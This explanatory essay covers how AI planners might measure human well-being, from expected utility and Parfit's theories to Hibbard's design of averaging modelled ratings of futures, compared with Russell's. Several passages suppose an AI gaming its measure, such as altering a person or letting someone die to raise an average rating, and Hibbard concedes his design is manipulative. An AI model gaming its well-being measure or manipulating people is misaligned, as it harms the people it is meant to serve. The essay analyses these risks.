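# Subjective and objective measures of human well-being as a basis for AI decisions

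## What does it mean to measure well-being, and why would an AI need to?

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Governments, doctors and economists have long tried to measure it, some by asking people how their lives are going, others by using facts such as income, health and schooling. Designers of AI systems now face the same problem, because a system that chooses between actions to benefit people has to compare how each action would affect their well-being.

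Ethiopia's Ministry of Health, for example, is upgrading rural health posts to handle childbirth and postnatal care, but it cannot afford to upgrade them all. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system, developed with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute, that helps choose the sites. An algorithm divides a region into grid cells and counts the people living in the cells that a given set of facilities would serve. A language model then shifts facilities between districts to fit written advice from experts. Planners can limit how much coverage these changes sacrifice. At the strictest setting, the final plan keeps at least 63 per cent of the best attainable coverage.

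The coverage count is effectively a crude measure of each person's well-being under each plan. It assigns 1 to everyone within reach of a facility and 0 to everyone else, so covering a pregnant woman adds as much to the total as covering a young man who never sees a doctor.

A planner needs such numbers unless one plan is best for every resident. Most plans help some villages and pass over others, and a planner that knows only which plan each resident prefers cannot tell how large a gain in one village would make up for a loss in another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a formal treatment of healthcare under scarcity, assigns an explicit value to each pairing of a patient with a resource, such as a hospital bed or an hour of a clinician's time. The value is the health the patient can expect to gain from the resource. One possible unit is the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by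 the state of health in which the patient spends it. Planners often start from a much looser instruction, such as "Prioritize older individuals," an example from *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), a paper on training models from people's preferences. Someone then has to decide how many points an older person's care is worth.

### Outcomes and expected utility

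An outcome is one possible future that an action may lead to. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is according to some person or rule. Since actions rarely have certain results, a planner multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

The sum is the action's expected utility, and the planner picks the action for which it is highest.

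*VORTEX* (2025) has a simulation that shows the rule at work. An AI planner allots phone calls to 800 pregnant women, at most 400 calls a round, to keep them in touch with health services. A woman who stays engaged scores 0.8 and a woman who has dropped out scores 0.2. Suppose (these probabilities are invented) that a call would raise Asha's chance of staying engaged from 40 to 70 per cent:

- without a call: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44
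- with a call: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The call to Asha is worth 0.18. A call would raise Meera's chance from 60 to 80 per cent, and the same calculation gives 0.56 without a call and 0.68 with one, a gain of 0.12. If the planner has one call left, it should call Asha.

Now suppose that Meera has dangerously high blood pressure, so staying engaged is worth 1 to her and dropping out is worth 0. The forecasts are unchanged, but her gain from the call becomes 0.20, and the planner should call her instead. The base scores in the simulation are the same for every woman, so a planner using only those scores would never make this switch.

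Expected utility theory cannot supply the utilities an AI needs to act for people's sake. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The person must be able to compare any two gambles and must not prefer them in a circle. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. And mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, must not reverse the person's preference between them. These conditions require preferences to be consistent but don't require them to be about people's well-being. A planner that cared only about how many ambulances were green could meet all four. To act for people's sake, an AI must get its utilities from a view of what is good for people and a way of finding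 out how much of it each outcome holds.

### Three theories of well-being

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorted philosophical views of well-being into three kinds. This division is now standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

Hedonism, which philosophers still dispute, is the view that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern advocate, held that the value of a pleasure depends mainly on its intensity and duration. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that gives its user whatever experiences the user would most value, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of the user's life. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel,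 not just experience writing it. Hedonists can answer that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so caring about writing a real novel may itself bring more pleasure.

On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, whether or not the person knows it. Parfit points out that someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off for being deceived, even if they never find out. But people can want things that do them no good. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain. The addict wakes every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and always gets one. If well-being were a simple sum of fulfilled desires, the injection would make the addict better off. Desire theorists can avoid this conclusion by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or only those that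 a fully informed person would have. These restrictions still don't exclude the desire of John Rawls's gifted mathematician, who knows all the alternatives and wants above all to count blades of grass.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and the bad things might include being deceived and losing liberty or dignity. A desire theorist may agree that deception harms people but thinks it is bad because they don't want it, whereas a list theorist thinks its badness is the reason they don't want it. Critics call such lists elitist because they count things as benefiting people who neither enjoy nor ask for them. Some philosophers partly accept this objection and count a listed good only when the person also enjoys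 or wants it.

### From theory to measure

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life go well, and a measure is a procedure for putting a number on it. People use the words "subjective" and "objective" for both, which causes much confusion because the choice of theory is separate from the choice of measure. Someone may believe that health, friendship and knowledge make lives better whatever anyone thinks of them, and still use satisfaction questionnaires because they think people know better than any official how they are doing in these respects. A hedonist, who believes that only feelings count, may settle for records of income and illness after giving up on comparing different people's feelings.

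The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that economists turned to preferences because pleasure and pain were hard to measure and harder to compare. People reveal their preferences through their choices, and an analyst can rank and price them. Cost-benefit analysts still treat the satisfaction of preferences as the measure of welfare, and they take what people would pay for a change as a sign of how strongly they prefer it.

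Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that people's preferences are not always about their own interests, and that people with false beliefs may prefer what is worse for them. Well-being therefore cannot be the same as getting what one prefers. Hausman and McPherson still defend economists' practice of using preferences to measure well-being, arguing that preferences are good but fallible evidence of it. Sarch (2015) finds this defence incomplete because someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least better evidence than anything else.

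The designer of an AI system is in a similar position. They can choose a measure without settling whether Bentham was right, but they need some reason to think that it rises when lives go better, and that reason has to hold in the conditions where the AI will use the measure.

### Kinds of measure

A subjective measure, in the sense that matters here, is one taken from the judgement of the person whose life it is. An objective measure does not depend on that person's judgement. A town planning its health services could use any of these:

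| Measure | What the planner would record | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction rating | A resident rates her life at 6 out of 10 | Subjective |
| Rating of an imagined future | A resident pictures the town without a night clinic and rates that future at 0.3 | Subjective |
| Observed choice | A resident travels past the nearest clinic to reach another | Subjective, with reservations |
| Rule-based index | A fixed formula combines life expectancy, schooling and income | Objective |
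| Assessment by another person or a model | A nurse or an AI model judges how well a resident is doing | Objective |

Life-satisfaction ratings are the most familiar subjective measure. Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people in dozens of countries "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" and record a number. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich states, reports in its guidelines on subjective measures that close to 90 per cent of its member countries collected such data in national household surveys by 2023. Some governments use the results in setting their budgets. The guidelines also cover people's feelings at a given time and their sense that what they do is worthwhile.

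A self-report is not necessarily subjective in this sense. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), a paper on recommender systems, separates "I am tired", which reports a subjective state, from "I went to work today", which reports an objective one. An employer could confirm the second. The OECD makes the same distinction and leaves self-reported income out of subjective well-being. A questionnaire that asks only for such facts is an objective measure, even though every answer is a self-report.

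Surveys also record people's lives as they are now, while an AI choosing between plans needs estimates of well-being in futures that nobody has lived yet. It might try to predict how satisfied people would be after each plan, but the judgements people would make after different outcomes are not always comparable. Parfit describes choosing to stay at home with *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. If he had gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either. If never regretting a choice showed that it was better, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit proposes considering how strong the preference would be in each case.

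Another way to avoid the problem is to have people imagine both futures before the choice and rate them from their present point of view. Henry Sidgwick had earlier considered a similar idea, which Parfit quotes, that a person's good is what that person would want if all the consequences were correctly foreseen and "adequately realised in imagination". Sidgwick went on to reject it because even a well-informed desire may be irrational.

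Choices are harder to classify as subjective or objective. A click on a headline expresses the user's own judgement, so observed choice belongs on the subjective side of the table. But the user is judging only the headline, and someone else has decided that this judgement bears on the user's well-being. Early recommender systems often learned from clicks, which rewarded catchy headlines over good articles. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook later added dwell time, the time a user spends on a page before coming back. Stray and colleagues note that many people report watching more television than they endorse in hindsight.

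Preferences that a model infers come even less directly from the person. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), a language model acts as a town's social planner, dividing a budget among projects according to what residents want. Sometimes it works from votes the residents cast themselves, but when it has to infer their wishes from facts about the community, the judgement is largely the model's.

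Income and consumption were long the leading objective indicators of well-being, on the reasoning that people who can afford more have more options. The Cambridge research centre CRASSH, in *Anna Alexandrova on measuring well-being and alternatives to technocracy*, describes how development scholars later added child mortality, access to education and life expectancy. The United Nations' Human Development Index and the count of people within reach of an Ethiopian health post are both rule-based objective measures, because anyone who applies the same rules to the same records gets the same number.

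In a judged measure, someone else assesses the person's well-being, and increasingly a language model does this. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), researchers gave four models a short profile of a survey respondent (age, schooling, work, health and so on) and asked, "how satisfied is this person with their life nowadays?" Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six current models a similar task for 93,901 respondents in 66 countries and territories. The models got the link between income and average satisfaction roughly right, but they understated how much satisfaction varies within the same income group, by 24 per cent in the best case and about 60 per cent in the worst. Although the models try to predict what the person would say, their predictions count here as judged measures because the person never gives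 the answer.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014, revised 2015) depends heavily on how closely such predictions can match people's real answers, because the AI would put its questions to learned models of people and treat the replies as the people's own. Hibbard argues that an AI should base its choices on these self-assessed utilities because objective measures rely on rules, and possibly on other people's judgements, which leaves room for ambiguity and corruption. He adds that a person who gives every outcome the same number, however high or low, has no influence on what the AI chooses.

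## How could an AI get people to score possible futures?

Hibbard introduces utilities with the example of an AI police officer that sees a hitman aiming a gun at a victim. Each of the two may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, so there are nine outcomes. Hibbard gives each outcome a number, from 0 if both die to 1 if both escape unhurt. The AI shoots at the hitman because shooting has a higher expected utility than holding fire.

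An AI acting for a whole society would need a score for every future its actions might lead to, and Hibbard wants these scores to come from the people concerned. He first proposed a way to get them in the 2012 conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and developed it in chapter 7 of his book. In his method, one AI system watches people and learns a model of the world, which includes a model of each person. A second system uses those models to estimate how each person would score each possible future, then averages the scores and acts on the results.

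### Scores instead of written values

Hibbard doubts that people can write down their values once and let the AI work out what follows from them, though that would be simpler. He cites Muehlhauser and Helm's survey of the psychological literature, which describes experiments where men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers then handed each man the photograph he had chosen or sometimes, secretly, the other one. Many of the men who got the wrong photograph happily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard adds that people's quick reactions can conflict with their considered views, and that recent experience shifts both.

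Hibbard bases his alternative on machine translation. Programs built on rules written by expert linguists translated badly because language has too many special cases, and programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better. He expects the same of values, so his AI would collect a person's scores for a huge number of particular futures without asking for the rules behind them. The person would only have to look at each future to score it, without foreseeing cases as a rule writer must.

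The photograph experiments are good evidence that people explain their preferences badly, but they also cast doubt on scores, because someone who fails to notice the swap may not have had much of a preference in the first place. Hibbard would handle such inconsistency by averaging over many people, which cancels errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors that everyone shares.

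### One system watches, another acts

Only a powerful AI can learn what people value, but such an AI may be dangerous until it has learned what they value. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and proposes solving it by letting the first system learn but not act.

The first system still has to see how the world responds to an AI's actions, or its model will be poor. So a large number of separate "surrogate" AIs do the acting. Each one talks with a single person and never with the other surrogates, which, Hibbard argues, keeps any of them from forming a model of society as a whole. The first system watches these conversations, along with people's dealings with each other and with physical objects, for as long as its designers choose. It then looks for the program that best explains the record:

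λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) × φ(q), over all programs q

Here h is the record, q is a program that simulates the world, and P(h | q) is the probability that q produces exactly that record. φ(q) is a starting probability that favours short programs. In the 2012 paper, each extra bit of program length divides φ(q) by four. Suppose the record is 1, 0, 1. A program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 gives this record a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that works like a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the two programs are equally long, the first ranks slightly higher.

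Hibbard proves that this system would report its model accurately and do nothing else. It maximises only the product in the formula, and the record is complete before the calculation starts, so a false report could not increase the product. The system also does not predict what people will do with its report, so it cannot plan for their responses. However, the proof assumes that the surrogates exist. The 2012 paper describes them as safe and at human level, so somebody would have to build safe human-level AIs before any AI had learned human values.

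### From answers to one person's score

The second system takes over once the model is good enough. In the simplest version of the design, it runs the model forward to some possible future and asks the model of Ann, say, to rate her recent experience with a number between 0 and 1. The model is partly random, so it might give different replies on different runs. The system therefore takes an average in which likelier replies count for more. In slightly simplified notation, this is equation 7.7 of Hibbard's book:

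u_d(z′) = Σ P(z″ | z′) × w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

The letter d stands for the person and z′ for the future. Each z″ is one way the conversation might go after the question, and w(z″) is the number it ends with. The sum covers only conversations that produce a number within a time limit, so it is divided by their total probability, which may be less than 1. Suppose the model of Ann replies 1.0 with probability 0.45, replies 0.8 with probability 0.45, and otherwise gives no number within the limit. Her score is (0.45 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0.8) / 0.9 = 0.9.

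The system gets Ann's values by talking to the model, so nobody has to understand how the model represents them. Hibbard counts this as an advantage because people don't know how to find such values by inspecting a model's inner workings.

Because young children cannot rate futures competently, the AI instead uses ratings from models of their parents or guardians. A parent's rating of a child's future is a judged measure, so even this design does not rely entirely on self-assessed utilities.

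### Why models answer in place of people

Real people could not answer all the questions. If an AI had ten possible actions at each step and the world could respond to each in ten ways, there would be 100 possible outcomes after one step and 100 billion billion after ten. Hibbard thinks a sufficiently capable AI could learn to answer for people it has observed for long enough, much as long-married couples can finish each other's sentences.

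*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar system, ReQueST, built on a small scale. The system first learns to simulate its surroundings. It then makes up episodes of behaviour, asks a user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a second model to predict the labels. It includes some episodes that the second model rates very highly, so that the user can catch the model's mistakes before the agent acts on them. In a simple navigation task, with programs playing the part of users, the finished agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained by earlier methods failed 75 per cent of the time.

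In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring a three-dimensional arena where the agent would later have to collect apples. Contractors then spent ten hours drawing curves that scored each moment of imagined episodes from −1 to 1. When the arena had a cliff edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe falls than in ordinary trial-and-error training.

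The ten hours of drawing produced about 25,000 scores. Each time the agent planned its next moves, it compared 128 imagined episodes of 100 steps, so two rounds of planning needed more scores than the contractors had supplied, and a model had to fill in the rest. The contractors had instructions to score by the distance to the nearest apple and to mark down danger, so they were not judging anyone's well-being. The experiment is evidence that the scoring process can work in a simple setting, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn what a future is worth to somebody.

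Researchers are still combining world models with human preferences, as in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026). But people are harder to model than objects such as apples. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions with language-model agents, each starting from a real participant's answer. The agents reached consensus more often than the people had.

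### Looking at a future before it happens

In Equation 7.7, Ann rates a possible future as the person she would be in it. An AI could then raise its score by altering Ann, so Hibbard revises the design to have the model of Ann as she is now do the rating. Present-day Ann has not lived through that future, so she needs some way to inspect it.

The second system runs two copies of the world model, one stopped at the present and one at the end of the possible future. It asks the model of present-day Ann to rate the future world with a number and lets her explore it like a virtual world. The system reads her controls and sends back what she would see and hear in the future copy until she gives her rating. Equation 7.9 averages these ratings in the same way as equation 7.7.

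Each visit covers only a short interval at the end of a future. Earlier periods still count because the AI adds up the ratings for successive moments, discounting later ones. Hibbard would use a small discount so that long-term consequences keep most of their weight.

The visualisation spares people much of the imagining that Sidgwick's idea of a person's good would require. Hibbard thinks it can show a good deal about someone's health, freedom and happiness, but accepts that it is less accurate than living through the future. The acting system also supplies the software that turns the future into pictures and sound, so the ratings depend on how faithful those are.

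Hibbard responds that people would still give catastrophes low ratings. In the 2012 paper he argues that every sane person assigns human extinction almost the lowest possible value, so the average would also be near the lowest. This is plausible, but it helps only with futures that nearly everyone would recognise as terrible. An AI choosing between two tolerable plans may have to rely on much smaller differences in ratings.

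It is also unclear exactly what the ratings measure. The system asks Ann about her own dealings with the world, but she explores the whole future world before answering, and Hibbard allows that ratings may be selfish or altruistic. If Ann gives a future a lower rating because strangers suffer in it, that rating no longer measures only her own well-being.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

The last step is to combine the scores. Equation 7.8 adds up everyone's score for a future and divides by the number of people:

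u(z′) = Σ u_d(z′) / |D|

D is the set of people and |D| is how many there are. Equation 7.11 has the same form but uses the ratings that people's present-day models give after the visualisation. Suppose there are three people and two options, each with a certain result:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cal | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The AI chooses A because it has the higher average rating. Ann rates A 0.5 above B, Ben rates B only 0.3 above A, and Cal rates them equally, so a vote would have ended in a tie. Comparing the size of Ann's and Ben's preferences makes sense only if a tenth of a point means as much on Ann's scale as on Ben's. Hibbard also considers other ways of combining scores, including one that gives more weight to the worst off.

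The AI's forecasts also matter when the results are uncertain. If there is a 30 per cent chance that A fails and leaves everyone at 0.1, its expected score drops to 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33, and the AI chooses B. In Hibbard's design, the AI predicts the results and people only rate them. He contrasts this with democracy, where voters have to predict for themselves what their choices will lead to.

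The designers draw up the first list of people in D, and Hibbard suggests that those people could later decide by consensus who else counts as human. The AI averages over people alive now because averaging over a future population would reward it for creating people who are easy to please.

Deaths raise a similar problem. If the AI left dead people out of the average, it could raise option A's average from 0.43 to 0.60 by letting Cal die. Hibbard instead has the AI score a dead person as 0, so Cal's death would lower the average to 0.40.

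### Russell's version

Seven years after Hibbard's paper, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a similar approach in *Human Compatible* (2019), based on three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard compared his own design with each principle in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) and found a close match. He took the agreement as "a form of vindication" for his earlier paper, which had won a safety prize but then received little attention.

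Both men want a separate model for each person. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that a machine could in principle learn billions of these models, and that this is not an unreasonable demand given that Facebook already keeps over two billion profiles.

They differ more over where the information comes from, although less than the word "behaviour" suggests. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts requests, commands, stated preferences, choices and even inaction as behaviour, so rating a future would qualify. But a machine that relies on ordinary conduct has to allow for people's mistakes. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed a losing chess player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

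Hibbard's second system can ask the player's model directly. That shifts the difficulty to the first system, which has to build the model partly from the player's behavior. Hibbard admits that his 2012 paper should have cited research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behavior.

Russell imagines someone watching two films of lives they might lead, each detailed enough to amount to a virtual experience, and then saying which they prefer. He uses this to argue that adults have roughly consistent preferences, and adds that preventing catastrophe requires only that people can recognise one when they see it in detail. Hibbard, who has long worked on computer visualisation, would rather let people explore possible futures.

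A bigger difference is that Russell's viewer compares two futures, while Hibbard's rates each one separately. Ann, Ben and Cal would be deadlocked if they only made comparisons, because these don't show that Ann cares more about the choice than Ben does. Choices between gambles can provide some of the missing information. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars would persuade them to give up a guaranteed ten million, and they said about 50 per cent. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning a billion dollars has a utility of 1, ten million has a utility of about 0.5 for them. This method places outcomes on each person's own scale but does not show how one person's scale compares with another's.

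The designs also handle uncertainty about people differently. Suppose the AI thinks Ann is equally likely to rate A at 1.0 or 0.2. Hibbard's averaging sets her rating at 0.6, which lowers the average for A to 0.33, so the AI chooses B. If the AI asked Ann first, there would be an even chance that she would rate A at 1.0. The average would then rise to 0.47, and the AI would choose A.

In what Russell calls an assistance game, a person knows their own preferences and a robot has to serve those preferences without knowing what they are. The robot has a reason to ask because the answer may change what it should do. Hibbard's AI periodically relearns its model of people, but only because its designers build that in. It chooses its next action using utilities from the model it already has, so asking a person adds no value in that calculation.

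### Computing power and privacy

The 2012 paper proves that a computer could find the best world model in a finite number of steps. There is always a program that lists the record observation by observation, and Hibbard shows that no program longer than that one can be the best model, which limits the search. But the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the record, and in the book he concedes that no computer in this universe could carry out his equations exactly.

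To save effort, he suggests the standard methods of sampling possible futures at random and splitting the world model into parts, so that a conversation with one person needs only the part about that person. But a random sample can easily miss rare futures, and some of the worst futures may be rare.

The AI would also have to know everyone well enough to predict how they would rate any conceivable future. Hibbard calls the design extremely intrusive. He also calls it manipulative, because people's dislike of open manipulation would only push the AI towards subtler kinds. He says this goes against his own somewhat libertarian instincts. He defends the design by arguing that people already give up much of their privacy to search engines and phone companies, that any AI above human level will probably be intrusive, and that one built on everybody's values is the best available kind. He wants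 developers to be open about how the system works and to ask people to consent to being modelled in return for a say in its choices.

Hibbard also describes two ways of opting out. People could refuse to talk to a surrogate but still let the first system observe and model them, perhaps less accurately. Or they could refuse modelling altogether and have no direct influence on what the AI does. If Ann refused modelling, the averages for Ben and Cal alone would be 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, and the AI would switch to B. Her interests would then count only to the extent that Ben and Cal's ratings reflected concern for her.

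## Why prefer a person's own judgement?

Hibbard gives his reasons for relying on self-assessed utilities in a single paragraph of section 7.8 of his book, with some support from the pages just before it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An objective measure needs rules, and may also need other people to judge how well someone is doing.
2. Rules written in words are ambiguous, so somebody has to decide the doubtful cases.
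3. Judges may be corrupt or fail to represent everyone fairly, and they could never get through all the possible futures an AI has to compare.
4. A person who rates their own future needs neither a rule nor a judge.
5. One person's ratings can do little harm. They must lie between 0 and 1, they carry the same weight as anyone else's, and they affect the choice only if they differ between outcomes.
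6. An AI should therefore base its choices on people's own ratings.

An objective measure needs rules or judges almost by definition, and the limit on one person's influence follows from arithmetic. Most of the other claims are empirical, since some rules are far more ambiguous than others and some judges are far easier to corrupt. Even the claim that self-rating needs no judge is partly empirical in Hibbard's design, because the AI gets the ratings from a learned model of the person. If the model is inaccurate, its ratings are another outside opinion about how that person is doing. The limit on influence also applies only to individuals. If millions of people share a false belief, their errors all push the average the same way.

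Hibbard's argument also needs a further premise, that either people's ratings tend to be higher when their lives go better or there is some reason to follow the ratings even when they are wrong. If the AI rolled dice to get each person's rating of each future, the numbers would need no interpretation, bribes could not change them, and no single number would have much influence, but the AI's choices would do people no good. Hibbard says little about either alternative, but philosophers have defended both.

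### Trusting voters

Hibbard defends relying on people's own judgement by comparing it with democracy. Voters may be selfish or foolish, yet many countries trust them to choose their governments. He thinks the general population is arguably more trustworthy than a set of rules that a few people interpret. He also likens the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote", and expects each person's self-interest to balance everyone else's.

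He then argues that trusting the collective judgement of all humans carries risks. He points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy, and that slavery lasted in the United States for most of a century after the constitution set up a democracy there.

Neither Nazi rule nor American slavery is a simple example of a majority getting its way. The Nazis' best result in a free national election was about 37 per cent of the vote, in July 1932, and Hitler became chancellor because the president appointed him. Enslaved Americans could not vote, although by 1860 they made up more than half the population of South Carolina and Mississippi. Slavery therefore shows why it matters who gets to give ratings, a choice that Hibbard's design leaves to the designers.

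A majority could still mistreat a minority even if everyone gave ratings. Suppose nine people rate a plan at 0.7 and the tenth, whose home it would destroy, rates it at 0.1. The average is 0.64, so the plan beats an alternative that all ten rate at 0.63. Hibbard proposes passing each rating through a function f that rises more steeply at the bottom of the scale than at the top. For example, f(u) = (3u − u²)/2 fits his conditions. The harmful plan then scores 0.739 and the alternative 0.747, so the AI spares the tenth person's home. But if the nine rated the harmful plan at 0.8, it would score about 0.81 and the AI would choose it. The function increases how much others must gain before the AI sacrifices someone, but it doesn't rule out the sacrifice as a constitutional right might.

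### What people know about their own lives

John Stuart Mill argued that people are good judges of their own lives. In *On Liberty* (1859) he wrote that, about their own feelings and circumstances, the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. He also argued that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

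Mill's claim covers feelings and circumstances. It doesn't make people experts on medicine or on the effects of a new railway. This suits Hibbard's design, which leaves the predictions to the AI. But Mill was comparing individuals with a distant public that knew little about them, whereas Hibbard's AI would have watched each person for years. It might know Ann's circumstances better than she does. It would be harder for the AI to know her feelings better than she does, since much of its evidence about them would come from what she says.

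Medical researchers have tested how well outsiders judge patients' quality of life by comparing their ratings with the patients' own. *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (Gerhart et al., 1994) reports a survey of 233 emergency staff, including doctors and nurses. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, whereas 92 per cent of 128 people with such injuries were glad to be alive. Staff who make this mistake might be too quick to assume that a patient would not want treatment.

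The public also tends to rate illness as worse than patients do. *Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) cites studies that used a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The public rated life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. For life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, the figures were 0.80 and 0.92.

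These gaps would change an AI's choices. A treatment that gives a dialysis patient ten more years is worth 3.9 quality-adjusted life years by the public's figure and 5.6 by the patients'. But a cure for kidney failure is worth more by the public's figure, at 0.61 for each year of full health in place of dialysis, compared with 0.44 by the patients'. An AI that used patients' ratings would therefore give more weight to extending sick people's lives, relative to curing them, than one that used the public's.

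Relatives judge a person's well-being better than strangers do. Sneeuw, Sprangers and Aaronson (2002) reviewed 23 studies that compared chronically ill patients' ratings with those of relatives or health workers. Agreement was moderate to high, and when the ratings differed, the relatives and health workers usually reported more problems than the patients did. Predicting what a patient would choose is harder. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates, mostly close family, correctly predicted the patient's treatment preference 68 per cent of the time.

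A disagreement between patients and healthy people doesn't show who is right. Patients might say they are happier than they are, or might have forgotten what good health was like. Riis and colleagues (2005) tested the first possibility by giving handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people and asking about their mood many times a day for a week. The two groups' average moods were not significantly different, though the healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much less happy. This is good evidence that the patients weren't just exaggerating their happiness on questionnaires. But Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering Colostomies?*, found that people whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with one lower than current patients did. Former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, so their lower ratings make it harder to treat current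 patients' ratings as simply correct.

These studies also raise a difficulty for Hibbard's revised design, in which present-day Ann rates the future. If she is healthy now and the future has her on dialysis, she is rating an illness she doesn't have, like the public in these studies. The evidence that patients know best supports his first formula, in which Ann rates her life as she lives it, better than it supports the safer one he adopts. A virtual visit to the future might help her consider the rest of her life as well as the hospital appointments, but nobody has shown how much it would help.

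### Whose decision is it?

Other philosophers argue that a person's own view should count even when it is wrong. The economist John Harsanyi called this idea preference autonomy in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He held that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted to add up everyone's utility, as Hibbard does, but under this principle whoever does the sum may not substitute their own tastes for other people's.

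Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that well-being depends on what people want. They argue for pragmatic subjectivism, the view that public bodies should promote well-being as the people they serve conceive of it, even if an objective list theory is true. Their reasons concern the proper role of government and the respect it owes to citizens, so someone can accept these reasons and still think that many citizens are mistaken about the good life. Haybron and Tiberius agree on this approach to policy even though they defend different theories of well-being.

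Even if a town council is right that chess does people more good than bowling, there is a case for building the bowling alley its residents want, because the money is theirs and the council acts in their name. The case for deferring to people seems stronger when an AI plans for a whole society. The AI would have at least as much power as a council, and if a private company built it, people might have no way to vote it out.

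However, pragmatic subjectivism supports only part of Hibbard's proposal. Haybron and Tiberius want policy to follow people's values, meaning what they care about in a fairly stable way, rather than their passing preferences. They also leave officials free to choose how to measure progress. If residents value their health, the council can serve that value by counting infections, without asking anyone for a rating. On this view, residents decide what matters, but officials still have to choose between ratings and records, and the right choice may differ from one value to another.

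### People who have learned to expect little

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objects that deprived people often adjust their hopes to what seems possible. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, a badly deprived group. A planner who relied on those answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

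Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet they seem to have felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them about it. They were much less content after that, so an AI that maximised their satisfaction would have had a reason to cancel the programme.

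Jon Elster had analysed the psychology behind such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what is attainable, as a Stoic might. An injured runner who comes to love chess hasn't necessarily fooled herself, but an observer may not be able to tell whether she has.

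Hibbard's method partly answers this objection, because people rate several futures and not just the life they have. A woman who never complains about dirty water may still rate a future with clean water higher once she has explored it. Nussbaum's case supports this, since the women's own judgement changed when they learned more.

The difference between a person's ratings of two futures may still be too small to reflect their need. Suppose Devi, who has never had clean water, rates her future at 0.60 without a village pump and 0.65 with one. Edward, who has always had every comfort, rates his future at 0.5 without a new golf course and 0.8 with it. If the AI can afford only one, it builds the golf course. Hibbard's f would not change this choice, because Devi's initial rating is no lower than Edward's. Blood tests would show that Devi needs the pump, which is a good argument for keeping objective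 measures for basic needs.

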